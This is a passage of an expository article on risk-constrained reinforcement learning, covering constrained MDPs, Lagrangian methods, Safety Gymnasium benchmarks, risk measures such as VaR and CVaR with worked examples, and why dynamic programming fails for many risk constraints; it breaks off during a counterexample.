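# Risk-constrained reinforcement learning and limits that can be changed after training

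## Limits on average cost and what they allow

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which counts events that the designer wants to keep rare, such as a robot's collisions or a vehicle's speeding. The agent must then collect reward while keeping the cost within a limit, which usually applies to the average cost. Risk-constrained reinforcement learning replaces the average with a measure that gives more weight to high-cost episodes. Some methods also let a user change the limit after training, without training a new agent. Both ideas depart from the average-cost problem, which has a tidy theory and a standard method of solution.

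### States, actions and costs

The mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step t, the agent observes a state (for a wheeled robot, its own speed and the distances to nearby objects), picks an action, receives a reward rₜ and moves to a new state. The environment draws the new state at random from a distribution that depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. It may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability. The return of an episode is the sum of γᵗrₜ over its steps, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step t = 10 adds about 0.35 to the return.

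The return varies from one episode to the next, so ordinary reinforcement learning maximises its expectation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes policy evaluation, which estimates the expected return of a given policy, from control, which looks for the best policy. Control is made easier by the fact that, under mild assumptions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the Bellman equation, which doesn't involve the history before the current state. It defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state.

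A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives every step a cost cₜ as well as a reward, and adds a limit b:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ b.

There may be several costs, each with its own limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained problems of this kind as the standard formalism for safe exploration in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Part of their argument is that a designer who instead subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision can't work out beforehand which penalty will lead to an acceptable number of collisions. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. With a limit, the designer can state the requirement directly. Somebody still has to write down the right cost function, and critics complain that constraints merely move the problem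 of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Ray and colleagues answer that techniques for learning reward functions from human data can learn cost functions too.

### Putting a price on cost

The usual way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. Write J_r for a policy's expected return and J_c for its expected cost, and let λ ≥ 0 be the price charged per unit of violation, the Lagrange multiplier. The method works with the quantity

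L = J_r − λ(J_c − b).

For any fixed policy, the smallest value of L over λ depends on whether the policy meets the limit. If it does, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. If the policy breaks the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound. Choosing the policy with the largest minimum is therefore the same as solving the CMDP, since no policy that breaks the limit can be chosen. Sootla and colleagues derive the multiplier this way, with the signs reversed because they minimise.

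That form is no easier to solve than the original, so *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) swaps the order. It first finds the best policy for a given λ, then looks for the λ that makes the resulting value smallest. For a given λ, the term λb is constant, which leaves the expected discounted sum of r − λc to maximise. This is an ordinary MDP with a single "scalarised" reward, which any standard algorithm can be applied to.

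Training then alternates between two moves. The agent improves its policy on the reward r − λc for a while. The algorithm next measures the average cost of recent episodes and updates the multiplier,

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − b)),

where η is a step size. With η = 0.01 and a limit of 25, an average cost of 40 raises λ by 0.15, and an average of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The price climbs until the agent finds violations too expensive and sinks when there is room to spare.

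The method is simple but compares well with more elaborate ones. Ray and colleagues added it to two common algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which improve a neural-network policy in small steps. They compared both with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which solves a small constrained problem at every update. They scaled the results over eighteen tasks so that unconstrained PPO had a return of 1 and an excess cost of 1. On this scale, CPO had a return of 0.78 and an excess cost of 0.59, while PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a return of 0.24 and an excess cost of 0.03.

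This method is simple, but it is sensitive to the step size used to update the multiplier λ. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that a large step size makes training oscillate and a small one slows it down. In its experiments, PPO with a multiplier spent more of its training far above or far below the limit than CPO did. A PID controller, which sets λ from the current violation, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, reduced the time spent far above the limit.

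### Why the best policy may have to toss a coin

An optimal policy for a CMDP needs no memory either, a result that Moghimi and Ávila Pires take from Eitan Altman's 1999 book. A policy's expected return and expected cost depend only on how often it takes each action in each state, with a visit at step t counted as γᵗ. For any policy with memory, we can build a memoryless policy that chooses each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the first policy's discounted visits to the state. The two policies then have the same discounted frequencies, and so the same expected return and expected cost. The memoryless policy has to randomise in any state where these shares are not all 0 or 1.

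Sootla and colleagues, however, wrote that without an equivalent of the Bellman equation for the constrained problem, it was unclear whether a policy based only on the state could be optimal. Their definition lets reward and cost have different discount factors. When these differ, the argument above does fail, because one set of frequencies can no longer be used to calculate both totals.

An example from the appendix of Moghimi and Ávila Pires shows what the randomising can look like. It has one state and two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is; "stop" gives 0 and ends the episode. The agent must maximise its return while keeping that return to at most 1, so the reward is also the cost. The sensible plan is to stay once and then stop, but a memoryless policy cannot follow it because the state looks the same before and after the first stay. It can only choose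 a probability p of staying.

Let V be its expected return. With probability p the agent earns 1 and is back where it began, one step later, so

V = p(1 + γV), which gives V = p/(1 − γp).

V grows with p, so the agent should stay as often as the limit permits. Setting V = 1 gives p = 1 − γp, so p = 1/(1 + γ). The frequencies give the same number. Under the sensible plan, the agent is in the state twice, with weights 1 and γ, and stays only the first time, so staying makes up 1/(1 + γ) of the total weight.

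With γ = 0.9 the probability of staying is about 0.526, and episodes turn out as follows.

| Number of stays | Return | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 24.9% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 13.1% |
| 3 | 2.71 | 6.9% |
| 4 or more | 3.44 or more | 7.7% |

About 47% of episodes earn nothing, 25% earn exactly 1, and 28% overshoot. The overshooting episodes have an average return of 2.71, nearly three times the limit. The average across all episodes is exactly 1, and the policy is optimal in the CMDP. If the agent could keep a running total of its earnings, it could carry out the sensible plan, which would also be optimal. But the plan and the coin toss would rank equally under the average constraint, because they have the same expected return.

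The same indifference arises in the Lagrangian method. After scalarisation, the reward for staying is 1 − λ. When λ is below 1, the best policy stays for ever and collects a return of 10; when λ is above 1, it stops at once and collects nothing. At λ = 1 every policy is equally good, so no value of λ makes p = 0.526 the only best choice. An algorithm that solved each scalarised problem exactly would switch between staying for ever and stopping at once as λ crossed 1. Practical algorithms change the policy gradually, which makes the switch less abrupt, but this effect plausibly causes some of the oscillation in real training.

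The solution also applies only to the limit it was computed for. For a general limit b (up to 10, the total for staying forever), the same algebra gives p = b/(1 + γb), so a user who decides to allow 2 instead of 1 needs p = 0.71. Only one number has to change in this example, but a neural network trained on a fixed limit ordinarily needs another training run.

### Safety Gymnasium and its pass mark

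Researchers often test these methods on Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks that Ji and colleagues built to extend OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). Its Velocity and Navigation tasks matter most here. In the Velocity tasks, a simulated body, such as a four-legged "ant", a hopper or a humanoid, earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which its speed exceeds a threshold. In the Navigation tasks, a robot drives or walks to a series of goals, presses buttons or pushes a box, and incurs cost when it enters a hazardous area, touches a pillar or knocks a fragile vase. The layout of the Navigation tasks changes at random from episode to episode. A task's name combines the robot, the activity and the difficulty. In CarGoal1, for example, a small car drives to goals at level 1, the easier of the two constrained levels.

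Agents trained without a constraint incur high costs. In the half-cheetah Velocity task, plain PPO averaged a return of about 7,014 and a cost of 933 per episode, while PPO with a multiplier had a return of about 3,025 and a cost of zero. Across the Velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues report that the multiplier reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45%.

The customary limit on the total cost of an episode is 25. Ray and colleagues used it in their experiments, where an episode lasted 1,000 steps and each unsafe step had a cost of 1, so the agent could be unsafe for 2.5% of the time. They did not build the limit into the tasks because they regarded it as the designer's choice. Ji and colleagues also used 25 in their experiments. Researchers apply the limit to the undiscounted total, even though the algorithms usually discount costs during training.

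A policy's return counts only if its average cost is below the limit. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that fails the constraint below every agent that meets it. (They also compared how much cost agents ran up during training, which Moghimi and Ávila Pires leave out of their ranking.) In Ji and colleagues' results for CarGoal1, where the limit is 25, TRPO with a multiplier reached a return of 27.5 but fails because its average cost was 27.3. It therefore ranks below two methods with lower returns that met the limit. RCPO, another Lagrangian method, had a return of 18.5 at a cost of 21.5, and PPO with a multiplier had a return of 14.6 at a cost of 9.8. Ji and colleagues computed these averages from ten evaluation rounds over several training runs, so the two points by which TRPO exceeded the limit may be partly noise.

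A limit on average cost does not restrict how much the cost varies between episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a plain Lagrangian agent on CarGoal1 as a baseline, with a limit of 25, and tested the agent from each of five training runs for 1,000 episodes. The average cost was 19.2, well within the limit. But the cost exceeded 25 in 29.2% of episodes, and it averaged 48.1 in those episodes, almost twice the limit. The remaining episodes must have averaged about 7. An agent with a cost of 19 in every episode would be rated equally safe if judged by average cost.

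The two-action example showed the same pattern, though probably for a different reason. The spread in that example came entirely from the policy choosing its actions at random. In CarGoal1, some random layouts put more hazards in the way than others, and an agent with a limit on its average cost can drive through hazards in the hard layouts as long as its cost in the easy ones is low enough to compensate.

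Average cost is the right thing to limit when heavy and light days cancel out, as they do for fuel or motor wear but not for injuries. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that an expected-cost limit treats rare, severe cost events as equal to frequent, mild ones. They propose judging safety during training by the number of consecutive unsafe steps. Sootla and colleagues go further and want the limit to hold with probability one. They give the example of an aircraft, for which a 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be good enough.

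## How a constraint can take risk into account

Suppose three policies face a limit of 25 on the total cost of an episode. The steady policy costs 24 every time. The disaster policy costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 240 with probability 0.1. The near-miss policy costs 20 with probability 0.9 and 26 with probability 0.1. Their average costs are 24, 24 and 20.6, so all three meet a limit on the average. A designer who worries about the 240 has to constrain something else, usually a risk measure, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines as a function that assigns a single number to a random variable. Many risk measures exist, and they rank these three policies differently.

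### How often the cost may exceed the limit

Write C for the total cost of an episode and b for the limit. The strictest constraint is the almost-sure limit that Sootla and colleagues want for aircraft:

P(C ≤ b) = 1.

Only the steady policy satisfies an almost-sure limit, which is a limit on the worst-case cost. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) calls the worst case arguably the most risk-averse measure, because nothing else about the distribution affects it. The near-miss policy fails because of a single unit of cost in a tenth of its episodes. No policy passes if bad luck can push the cost above b whatever the agent does.

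A chance constraint tolerates a small probability δ of exceeding the limit:

P(C > b) ≤ δ.

This constraint suits tasks where all failures are equally bad, such as a robot having to avoid an obstacle. It suits tasks where failures vary in severity less well. The disaster and near-miss policies both exceed 25 with probability 0.1, so both satisfy the constraint at δ = 0.1 and violate it at any smaller δ, even though the disaster policy overshoots by 215 and the near-miss policy by 1.

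A quantile limit states the same requirement in units of cost. The value-at-risk (VaR) at tail fraction α is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least 1 − α:

VaR_α(C) = min{z : P(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α}.

VaR at level α is at most b exactly when P(C > b) ≤ α, which is the chance constraint with δ = α. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) therefore calls both "chance constraints". VaR can be badly misleading as a score. At α = 0.1, it is 24 for the steady policy, 20 for the near-miss policy and 0 for the disaster policy, which therefore looks the safest.

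The VaR of two combined risks can also exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose a robot faces two independent hazards, each with the cost distribution of the disaster policy. At α = 0.1, each hazard has a VaR of 0, so an engineer who used VaR to check them one at a time would find no risk in either. But at least one hazard strikes in 19% of episodes, so the VaR of their total cost is 240. A risk measure for costs is called "coherent" if it meets four standard conditions: higher costs never lower the risk, adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that amount, doubling every cost doubles the risk, and the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. VaR breaks the last condition, as the robot example shows. Coherent measures are also convex, while VaR is not, and *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) notes that non-convex measures are hard to optimise.

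### How high the cost may go

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at tail fraction α is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes. With α = 0.1, CVaR is 24 for the steady policy, 240 for the disaster policy and 26 for the near-miss policy. CVaR is coherent. For example, each of the two hazards has a CVaR of 240, and their sum has a CVaR of 264, well below 240 + 240 = 480.

Papers often write CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at or above VaR, as *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. That works for continuous distributions but can fail when a single value carries a lump of probability. The disaster policy has a VaR of 0 and its cost is always at least 0, so the conditional average covers every episode and comes to 24 instead of 240. A formula that Chow and colleagues take from Rockafellar and Uryasev handles both cases.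 With (x)₊ short for max(x, 0),

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[(C − ν)₊]/α }.

The variable ν is a guess at where the tail begins. Raising ν slightly increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(C > ν)/α times that amount. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of episodes have a cost above ν and rises once fewer do, so the minimum is at VaR. If exactly a fraction α of episodes have a cost above VaR, dividing the expected excess over VaR by α gives the average excess within the tail, and adding VaR gives the average cost there. For the near-miss policy, the total is 20 + 0.6/0.1 = 26 at ν = 20, compared with 116 at ν = 10 and 30 at ν = 30.

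A wrong guess for ν can only overstate the risk, so the formula is useful for constraints. Chow and colleagues search for a policy and a ν together, subject to ν + E[(C − ν)₊]/α ≤ b. Any policy they find this way meets the CVaR limit, because its CVaR is no larger than the left side. Conversely, any policy that meets the CVaR limit also satisfies the new constraint when ν equals the policy's VaR. The two problems therefore have the same solutions, and once ν is fixed, the new constraint is on an ordinary expectation.

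Limiting CVaR also protects against a wrong model. Grand-Clément shows that, for a finite set of outcomes, CVaR equals the worst average an adversary could produce by changing the outcomes' probabilities without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. With α = 0.1, the adversary can make the 240 outcome certain. Limiting CVaR at this level therefore also limits the average cost if some episodes turn out to be up to ten times as likely as they were in the simulator.

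Papers define the level differently, either as the tail fraction or as one minus it. Chow and colleagues write 0.9 for a tail fraction of 0.1, and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses both conventions within a few lines. For the disaster policy, mistakenly averaging the worst 90% rather than the worst 10% gives 26.7 instead of 240.

Expected excess drops the tail fraction and counts only the part of the cost above the limit:

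E[(C − b)₊] ≤ ε.

The expected excess is 0 for the steady policy, 0.1 for the near-miss policy and 21.5 for the disaster policy. An allowance of ε = 1 would therefore permit the near-miss policy but rule out the disaster policy, which no chance constraint at the same limit can do. A limit of 25 on the CVaR of the worst 10% rules out both, though the near-miss policy exceeds that limit by only 1.

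| Policy | Mean | P(C > 25) | VaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Expected excess over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Disaster: 0 or 240 | 24 | 0.1 | 0 | 240 | 21.5 |
| Near-miss: 20 or 26 | 20.6 | 0.1 | 20 | 26 | 0.1 |

An expected-excess constraint with ε = 0 is the same as an almost-sure limit. The excess (C − b)₊ is never negative, so it can average zero only if it is zero with probability one, which means that C ≤ b with probability one. Conversely, if C ≤ b with probability one, the expected excess is zero.

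The other fact is a bound on CVaR:

CVaR_α(C) ≤ b + E[(C − b)₊]/α.

The bound follows from setting ν = b in the formula for CVaR. CVaR is the minimum of that formula over all ν, so it can't exceed the value at ν = b. The bound holds for every α. With b = 25 and ε = 0.5, the worst 10% of episodes average at most 30 and the worst 1% at most 75. Single episodes have no cap, because an overshoot of 5,000 with probability 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.5 to the expected excess.

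Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested a plain Lagrangian agent on CarGoal1. It exceeded the limit of 25 in 29.2% of episodes, and those episodes averaged 48.1, which is 23.1 over the limit. Its expected excess was therefore about 0.292 × 23.1, or 6.7. The worst 10% of its episodes must have averaged at least 48.1 and, by the bound, at most about 92.

Setting ε to zero causes two problems for the Lagrangian method. The theory of multipliers usually requires that some policy meet the constraint with room to spare, which is impossible here because expected excess cannot be negative. For the same reason, the multiplier would rise after every overshoot and never fall. Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small positive ε to avoid these problems, and because an agent's estimates of its own cost distribution are imperfect.

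### Other ways to weight bad outcomes

CVaR gives equal weight to every episode in the tail and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure lets the weight vary. Let q(u) be the cost at quantile u, so that q(0.9) is the 90th percentile. The measure is

∫₀¹ q(u) σ(u) du,

where the weight σ is non-negative, never decreases with u and integrates to 1. A constant σ = 1 gives the mean, and a σ equal to 1/α on the worst fraction α and 0 elsewhere gives CVaR. Every spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions, as Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, explain. An even mix of the mean and the CVaR of the worst 10% scores the steady policy at 24, the disaster policy at 132 and the near-miss policy at 23.3. With a limit of 25, it accepts the near-miss policy, which a limit on CVaR alone rejects.

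*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) lists several other weightings. One is the "dual power" measure, which for costs has weight σ(u) = k·uᵏ⁻¹. When k is a whole number, it is the expected cost of the worst of k independent episodes. For k = 5 it is 24 for the steady policy, 98.3 for the disaster policy and 22.5 for the near-miss policy. Such measures are partly meant to address "blindness to success", in which an agent that maximises the CVaR of its return has no reason to improve its good outcomes. This problem matters less in a constraint on cost, because the agent maximises its return separately and a cost well under the limit needs no further reduction.

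Entropic risk puts the weighting on the size of the cost instead of its rank:

(1/β) log E[exp(βC)], with β > 0.

For small β, Prashanth and Fu approximate entropic risk as the mean plus β/2 times the variance. As β grows, entropic risk approaches the worst-case cost. With β = 0.01, the three policies have entropic risks of 24, 69.4 and 20.6. A limit b on entropic risk also controls large overshoots, since Markov's inequality, applied to exp(βC), gives P(C ≥ b + k) ≤ exp(−βk). Chow and colleagues call choosing β "often challenging", and the choice depends on the units, so a designer who switches from counting cost in dollars to cents must divide β by 100. Prashanth and Fu find it more natural to limit the variance or the probability of a long delay. But a variance limit penalises unusually low costs as well as unusually high ones. Entropic value-at-risk avoids the choice of β by minimising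 (1/β) log(E[exp(βC)]/α) over all positive β, so the designer only has to set the tail fraction α.

Several of these measures belong to one family, the optimized certainty equivalents. For costs, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, write them as

min over t of { t + E[φ(C − t)] }.

We can think of t as an amount incurred with certainty, and of φ as the correction for ending up above or below it. Choosing φ(x) = (x)₊/α gives CVaR, with t in the role of ν, while φ(x) = (exp(βx) − 1)/β gives entropic risk and φ(x) = x gives the mean. An algorithm that can adjust t alongside the policy can therefore handle any of them by changing only φ.

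### Episodes, states and steps

All the formulas so far apply to the total cost of an episode, as assessed at its start. They can also apply to the cost remaining from each state or to the costs of individual steps, but this changes the guarantee.

For example, a delivery vehicle might meet an icy bridge in 1% of its episodes, where the only cost is a 0.1 probability of incurring 240 while crossing. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the CVaR of an episode's total cost is the average over the worst 10% of episodes. This is 2.4, because a cost of 240 occurs in one episode in 1,000. At the bridge, the CVaR of the remaining cost is 240, because the crossing incurs that cost 10% of the time. A CVaR limit of 25 is therefore easily met when applied to the episode's total cost, but when it is applied to the remaining cost at every state, the value at the bridge is almost ten times the limit.

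The limit on the total is so lenient here because bridge episodes are rare enough to all fall within the worst 10% of episodes. Only their average cost of 24 matters, so the vehicle may take risks once it reaches the bridge. After a lucky start, the agent becomes more cautious, because only extreme outcomes could still put the episode among the worst 10%. Moghimi and Ku describe this change in caution as a feature of "static" risk measures, which apply to the whole episode. A policy that is best for the worst 10% of episodes seen from the start may not be best for the worst 10% seen from the bridge. This conflict is known as time inconsistency.

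A limit on the cost to come, enforced at every state, is stricter than a limit on the episode total, because the start is one of those states and the cost to come there is the whole total. However, it ignores past cost, so an agent that has already incurred a cost of 24 gets the same allowance for the future as one that has incurred none. Many practical algorithms apply a risk measure to the predicted future at each state because it is convenient. Moghimi and Ku, citing Lim and Malik, warn that choosing actions this way does not necessarily optimise the risk of the episode total.

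Nor need it optimise nested risk, also called dynamic risk, which builds the measure up one step at a time:

ρ(c₀ + γρ(c₁ + γρ(c₂ + …))).

In the bridge example, the inner CVaR values the bridge at 240. The outer CVaR then averages the worst 10% of a distribution that is 240 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, which gives 24. The same policy has a risk of 2.4, 24 or 240, depending on where we apply the formula. Nesting keeps the calculation simple because we can compute a state's value from only the values of the states that can follow it. However, the result depends on when the agent learns the outcome. If a single draw at the start decided whether the episode would cost 240, with the same overall probability of 0.001, the nested risk would fall from 24 to 2.4. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, entropic risk, including its two extremes, the mean and the worst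 case, is the only nested measure that depends only on the distribution of the total.

Lee and colleagues measure risk over single steps. They pick a step at random, giving step t the probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, and apply the risk measure to the value at that step. Suppose that unsafe steps cost 1 and all others cost 0. If a fraction p of the steps is unsafe, the CVaR over the worst 10% of steps is p/0.1, for any p up to 0.1, so limiting it is equivalent to limiting the average cost. For example, suppose that episodes last 1,000 steps and all steps count equally. A policy with 24 unsafe steps in every episode has p = 0.024, and so does a policy with 240 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten. Both have a CVaR of 0.24, so the constraint doesn't distinguish between them.

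Measuring risk over steps helps when some steps are much worse than others. For example, one policy might have a single collision with a cost of 24 in each 1,000-step episode, while another has 24 scrapes with a cost of 1 each. The episode totals are equal, but with α = 0.01, the worst 1% of steps average 2.4 for the first policy and 1 for the second. As α shrinks towards zero, the measure approaches the cost of the worst single step, however late it comes. Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage over measures of the discounted total, which give late events almost no weight. Prashanth and Fu make a similar distinction between the variance of the total cost and the variance of single-step costs.

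### The utility-constrained MDP

In *Discounted Markov decision processes with utility constraints* (2006), Kadota, Kurano and Yasuda studied a problem general enough to hold many of these constraints, and asked when it has an optimal policy. Moghimi and Ávila Pires call it the utility-constrained MDP (UCMDP) and write it as

maximise E[f(G)] subject to E[g(G)] ≤ 0,

where G contains the totals for an episode, here the return R and the cost C. The functions f and g say how much each combination of totals is worth or how much it counts as a violation, and the limit is part of g. With f = R and g = C − b, this is the ordinary CMDP. Replacing g by (C − b)₊ gives the almost-sure limit, and leaves the objective as it was.

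| Constraint | Function g | Extra variable |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | C − b | none |
| Chance or quantile limit | 1 if C > b and 0 otherwise, minus δ | none |
| Expected excess (almost-sure limit if ε = 0) | (C − b)₊ − ε | none |
| Entropic risk | exp(βC) − exp(βb) | none |
| CVaR | ν + (C − ν)₊/α − b | ν |
| Optimized certainty equivalent | t + φ(C − t) − b | t |
| Average of K CVaRs | weighted sum of K CVaR terms, minus b | ν₁, …, ν_K |

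Entropic risk fits without an extra variable because the logarithm is increasing, so we can remove it from the constraint. CVaR and the other certainty equivalents fit once the agent chooses ν or t along with its policy. Variance also fits this way, because it is the minimum of E[(C − m)²] over m. A general spectral measure may combine infinitely many CVaRs, in which case a few extra variables are not enough. Moghimi and Ku use a formula for returns that optimises over a function h. For costs, this formula becomes the minimum, over convex functions h, of E[h(C)] plus a term that depends only on h and the weights.

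Other constraints can't be expressed using total costs alone. Nested risk, except for entropic risk, depends on when uncertainty resolves, and a limit on the cost to come needs a separate constraint for every state. The step-by-step measure of Lee and colleagues can be expressed using totals if we change the cost signal. For a fixed t, we replace each step's cost with t + (cost − t)₊/α and limit the expected sum of these new costs, as in a CMDP. Changing the cost signal doesn't help with the count of consecutive unsafe steps that Eckel and colleagues propose if the constraint can use only the totals, because ten unsafe steps in a row and ten scattered through an episode give the same total cost.

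## Why risk constraints resisted practical algorithms

Kadota, Kurano and Yasuda stated the utility-constrained problem in 2006. Twenty years later, Moghimi and Ávila Pires wrote that there was still no practical solution to it. Researchers had published algorithms for particular constraints, such as CVaR, but the standard methods rely on several properties of the average that most risk measures lack. This is easiest to see in small examples.

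### Policies that forget past cost

Suppose an agent makes a trip with two legs. The first leg has a cost of 0 or 20 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the junction before the second leg, the agent picks a fast route, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 15, or a slow route, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. The limit on the total cost is 25, and the state at the junction is the same whatever the first leg cost.

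An agent that always takes the fast route has an average cost of 10 + 15 = 25, so it meets a limit on the average and earns 10. But half of its trips cost 35, which is over the limit. Under an almost-sure limit, the fast route is allowed only if the first leg cost 0. A policy that doesn't use past cost must therefore always take the slow route, and it earns 4. A policy that uses the first leg's cost can take the fast route after a cost of 0 and the slow route after a cost of 20. It earns 7 on average and never exceeds the limit.

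| Choice at the junction | Average return | Possible total costs | Average cost | Trips over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 15, 35 | 25 | 50% |
| Fast or slow by coin toss | 7 | 0, 15, 20, 35 | 17.5 | 25% |
| Always slow | 4 | 0, 20 | 10 | 0% |
| Fast after 0, slow after 20 | 7 | 15, 20 | 17.5 | 0% |

The coin toss matches the policy with memory on average return and average cost, so only the last column separates them.

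The policy with memory still has a higher return than the blind policy if the constraint allows small violations. Suppose the expected excess over 25 may be as high as 0.5. The blind policy can then take the fast route with probability 0.1, which raises its return to 4.6. The policy with memory can take the fast route after every free first leg and with probability 0.1 after a costly one, for a return of 7.3. The two returns are equal only when the allowed expected excess reaches 5, at which point both policies may always take the fast route.

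An episode of 1,000 steps, each safe or unsafe, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible cost histories, and a policy that could respond differently to each could not be learned in practice. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) note that for many objectives other than the mean return, no policy based only on the current state is optimal. They also cite older results showing that learning history-based policies can be intractable. But these histories have only 1,001 possible total costs, so later methods track the total instead of the full history.

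### Why the risk of a total does not split into steps

The Bellman equation lets an agent work backwards from the end of an episode, choosing the best action in each state without having to revisit the choice. This works for average cost because the cost already incurred adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which is best. Also, the overall average is a weighted average of the average costs from each state the agent might reach, so lowering any one of them lowers the overall average.

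Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, turn these two reasons into properties that any measure must have for such a recursion to optimise it. The first, "translation", is that adding the same constant to two outcomes never reverses their ranking. The second, "independence", is that mixing each of them with a third outcome, in the same proportions, never reverses their ranking either.

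Expected excess lacks the translation property. Suppose one route always costs 12, while a second costs 30 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. At the start of an episode with a limit of 25, the first route has an expected excess of 0 and the second has 0.5, so the first is better. After the agent has incurred a cost of 20, the first route always exceeds the limit by 7. The second exceeds it by 25 with probability 0.1, so its expected excess is 2.5 and it is now the better choice.

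CVaR has the translation property, because adding a fixed cost raises it by that amount, but it lacks independence. Suppose a delivery vehicle reaches a river in 10% of its episodes and otherwise incurs no cost. It can take a detour that always costs 100, or an icy bridge that costs 240 with probability 0.1. At the river, the CVaR of the worst 10% is 100 for the detour and 240 for the bridge. Over whole episodes, the detour costs 100 in 10% of them, so its CVaR is still 100, while the bridge costs 240 in only 1% of them, so its CVaR is 24. An agent that works backwards would choose the detour at the river and then could not discover that the bridge was better for the whole episode.

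Very few measures have both properties. By the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous measure with the independence property must rank outcomes by the average of some function u of the total. If shifting the totals never changes the ranking, then u must satisfy

u(x + c) = a(c)u(x) + b(c), with a(c) > 0,

and the only continuous, non-constant solutions are linear and exponential functions. Marthe and colleagues prove accordingly that, with a finite horizon and no discounting, only the mean and the exponential utility can be optimised in this way, apart from measures that rank outcomes identically. Their theorem doesn't cover quantiles, which are not continuous in the required sense, but quantiles lack the independence property and so fail too.

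The theorem holds even if the agent stores the full distribution of future totals in every state. So a distributional critic, a network that estimates this distribution, can help measure a policy's risk but can't replace the missing memory. Discounting rules out even the exponential utility unless the algorithm changes the risk parameter at every step, which requires the policy to depend on time.

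With entropic risk, however, past cost doesn't change which option is best. Because exp(β(past + future)) equals exp(β·past) times exp(β·future), past cost multiplies the value of every option by the same factor. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) includes the result that, for each finite horizon, some deterministic policy without memory of the past is optimal for entropic risk.

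This exception helps little when the risk measure is only a constraint and the agent has a separate reward to maximise. On the two-leg trip, a Lagrangian agent with a constraint on entropic risk would maximise the average of R − λexp(βC). The fast route always adds 6 to the return, but the penalty it adds is multiplied by exp(β × the first leg's cost). With β = 0.1, that penalty is about 3.5λ after a cost of 0 and 25.7λ after a cost of 20. For any λ between about 0.23 and 1.72, the agent should therefore go fast after a cost of 0 and slowly after a cost of 20, so it again has to remember the first leg's cost.

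### An error in published algorithms for CVaR

One way around the Bellman equation's failure seemed to be to track the tail fraction instead of past cost. For a fixed policy, there is a correct formula of this kind. It is easiest to state for returns, where the worst outcomes are the lowest. Let p_s be the probability of moving to state s, and let ζ_s be the share of the worst episodes that pass through s. Then

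CVaR_α(R) = min over ζ of Σ ζ_s · CVaR at level αζ_s/p_s of the return from s,

where the shares add up to 1 and no level exceeds 1. We can picture an adversary who decides how to divide the tail among the states. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and three co-authors used the formula in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* to build a dynamic program that chooses the best action for each state and tail fraction. (Their program is different from the method in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, which keeps track of accumulated cost.) Several later papers adopted or extended it.

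*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the program can give the wrong answer. In its counterexample, an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and earns 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it always earns 10. The goal is to maximize CVaR at tail fraction 0.5.

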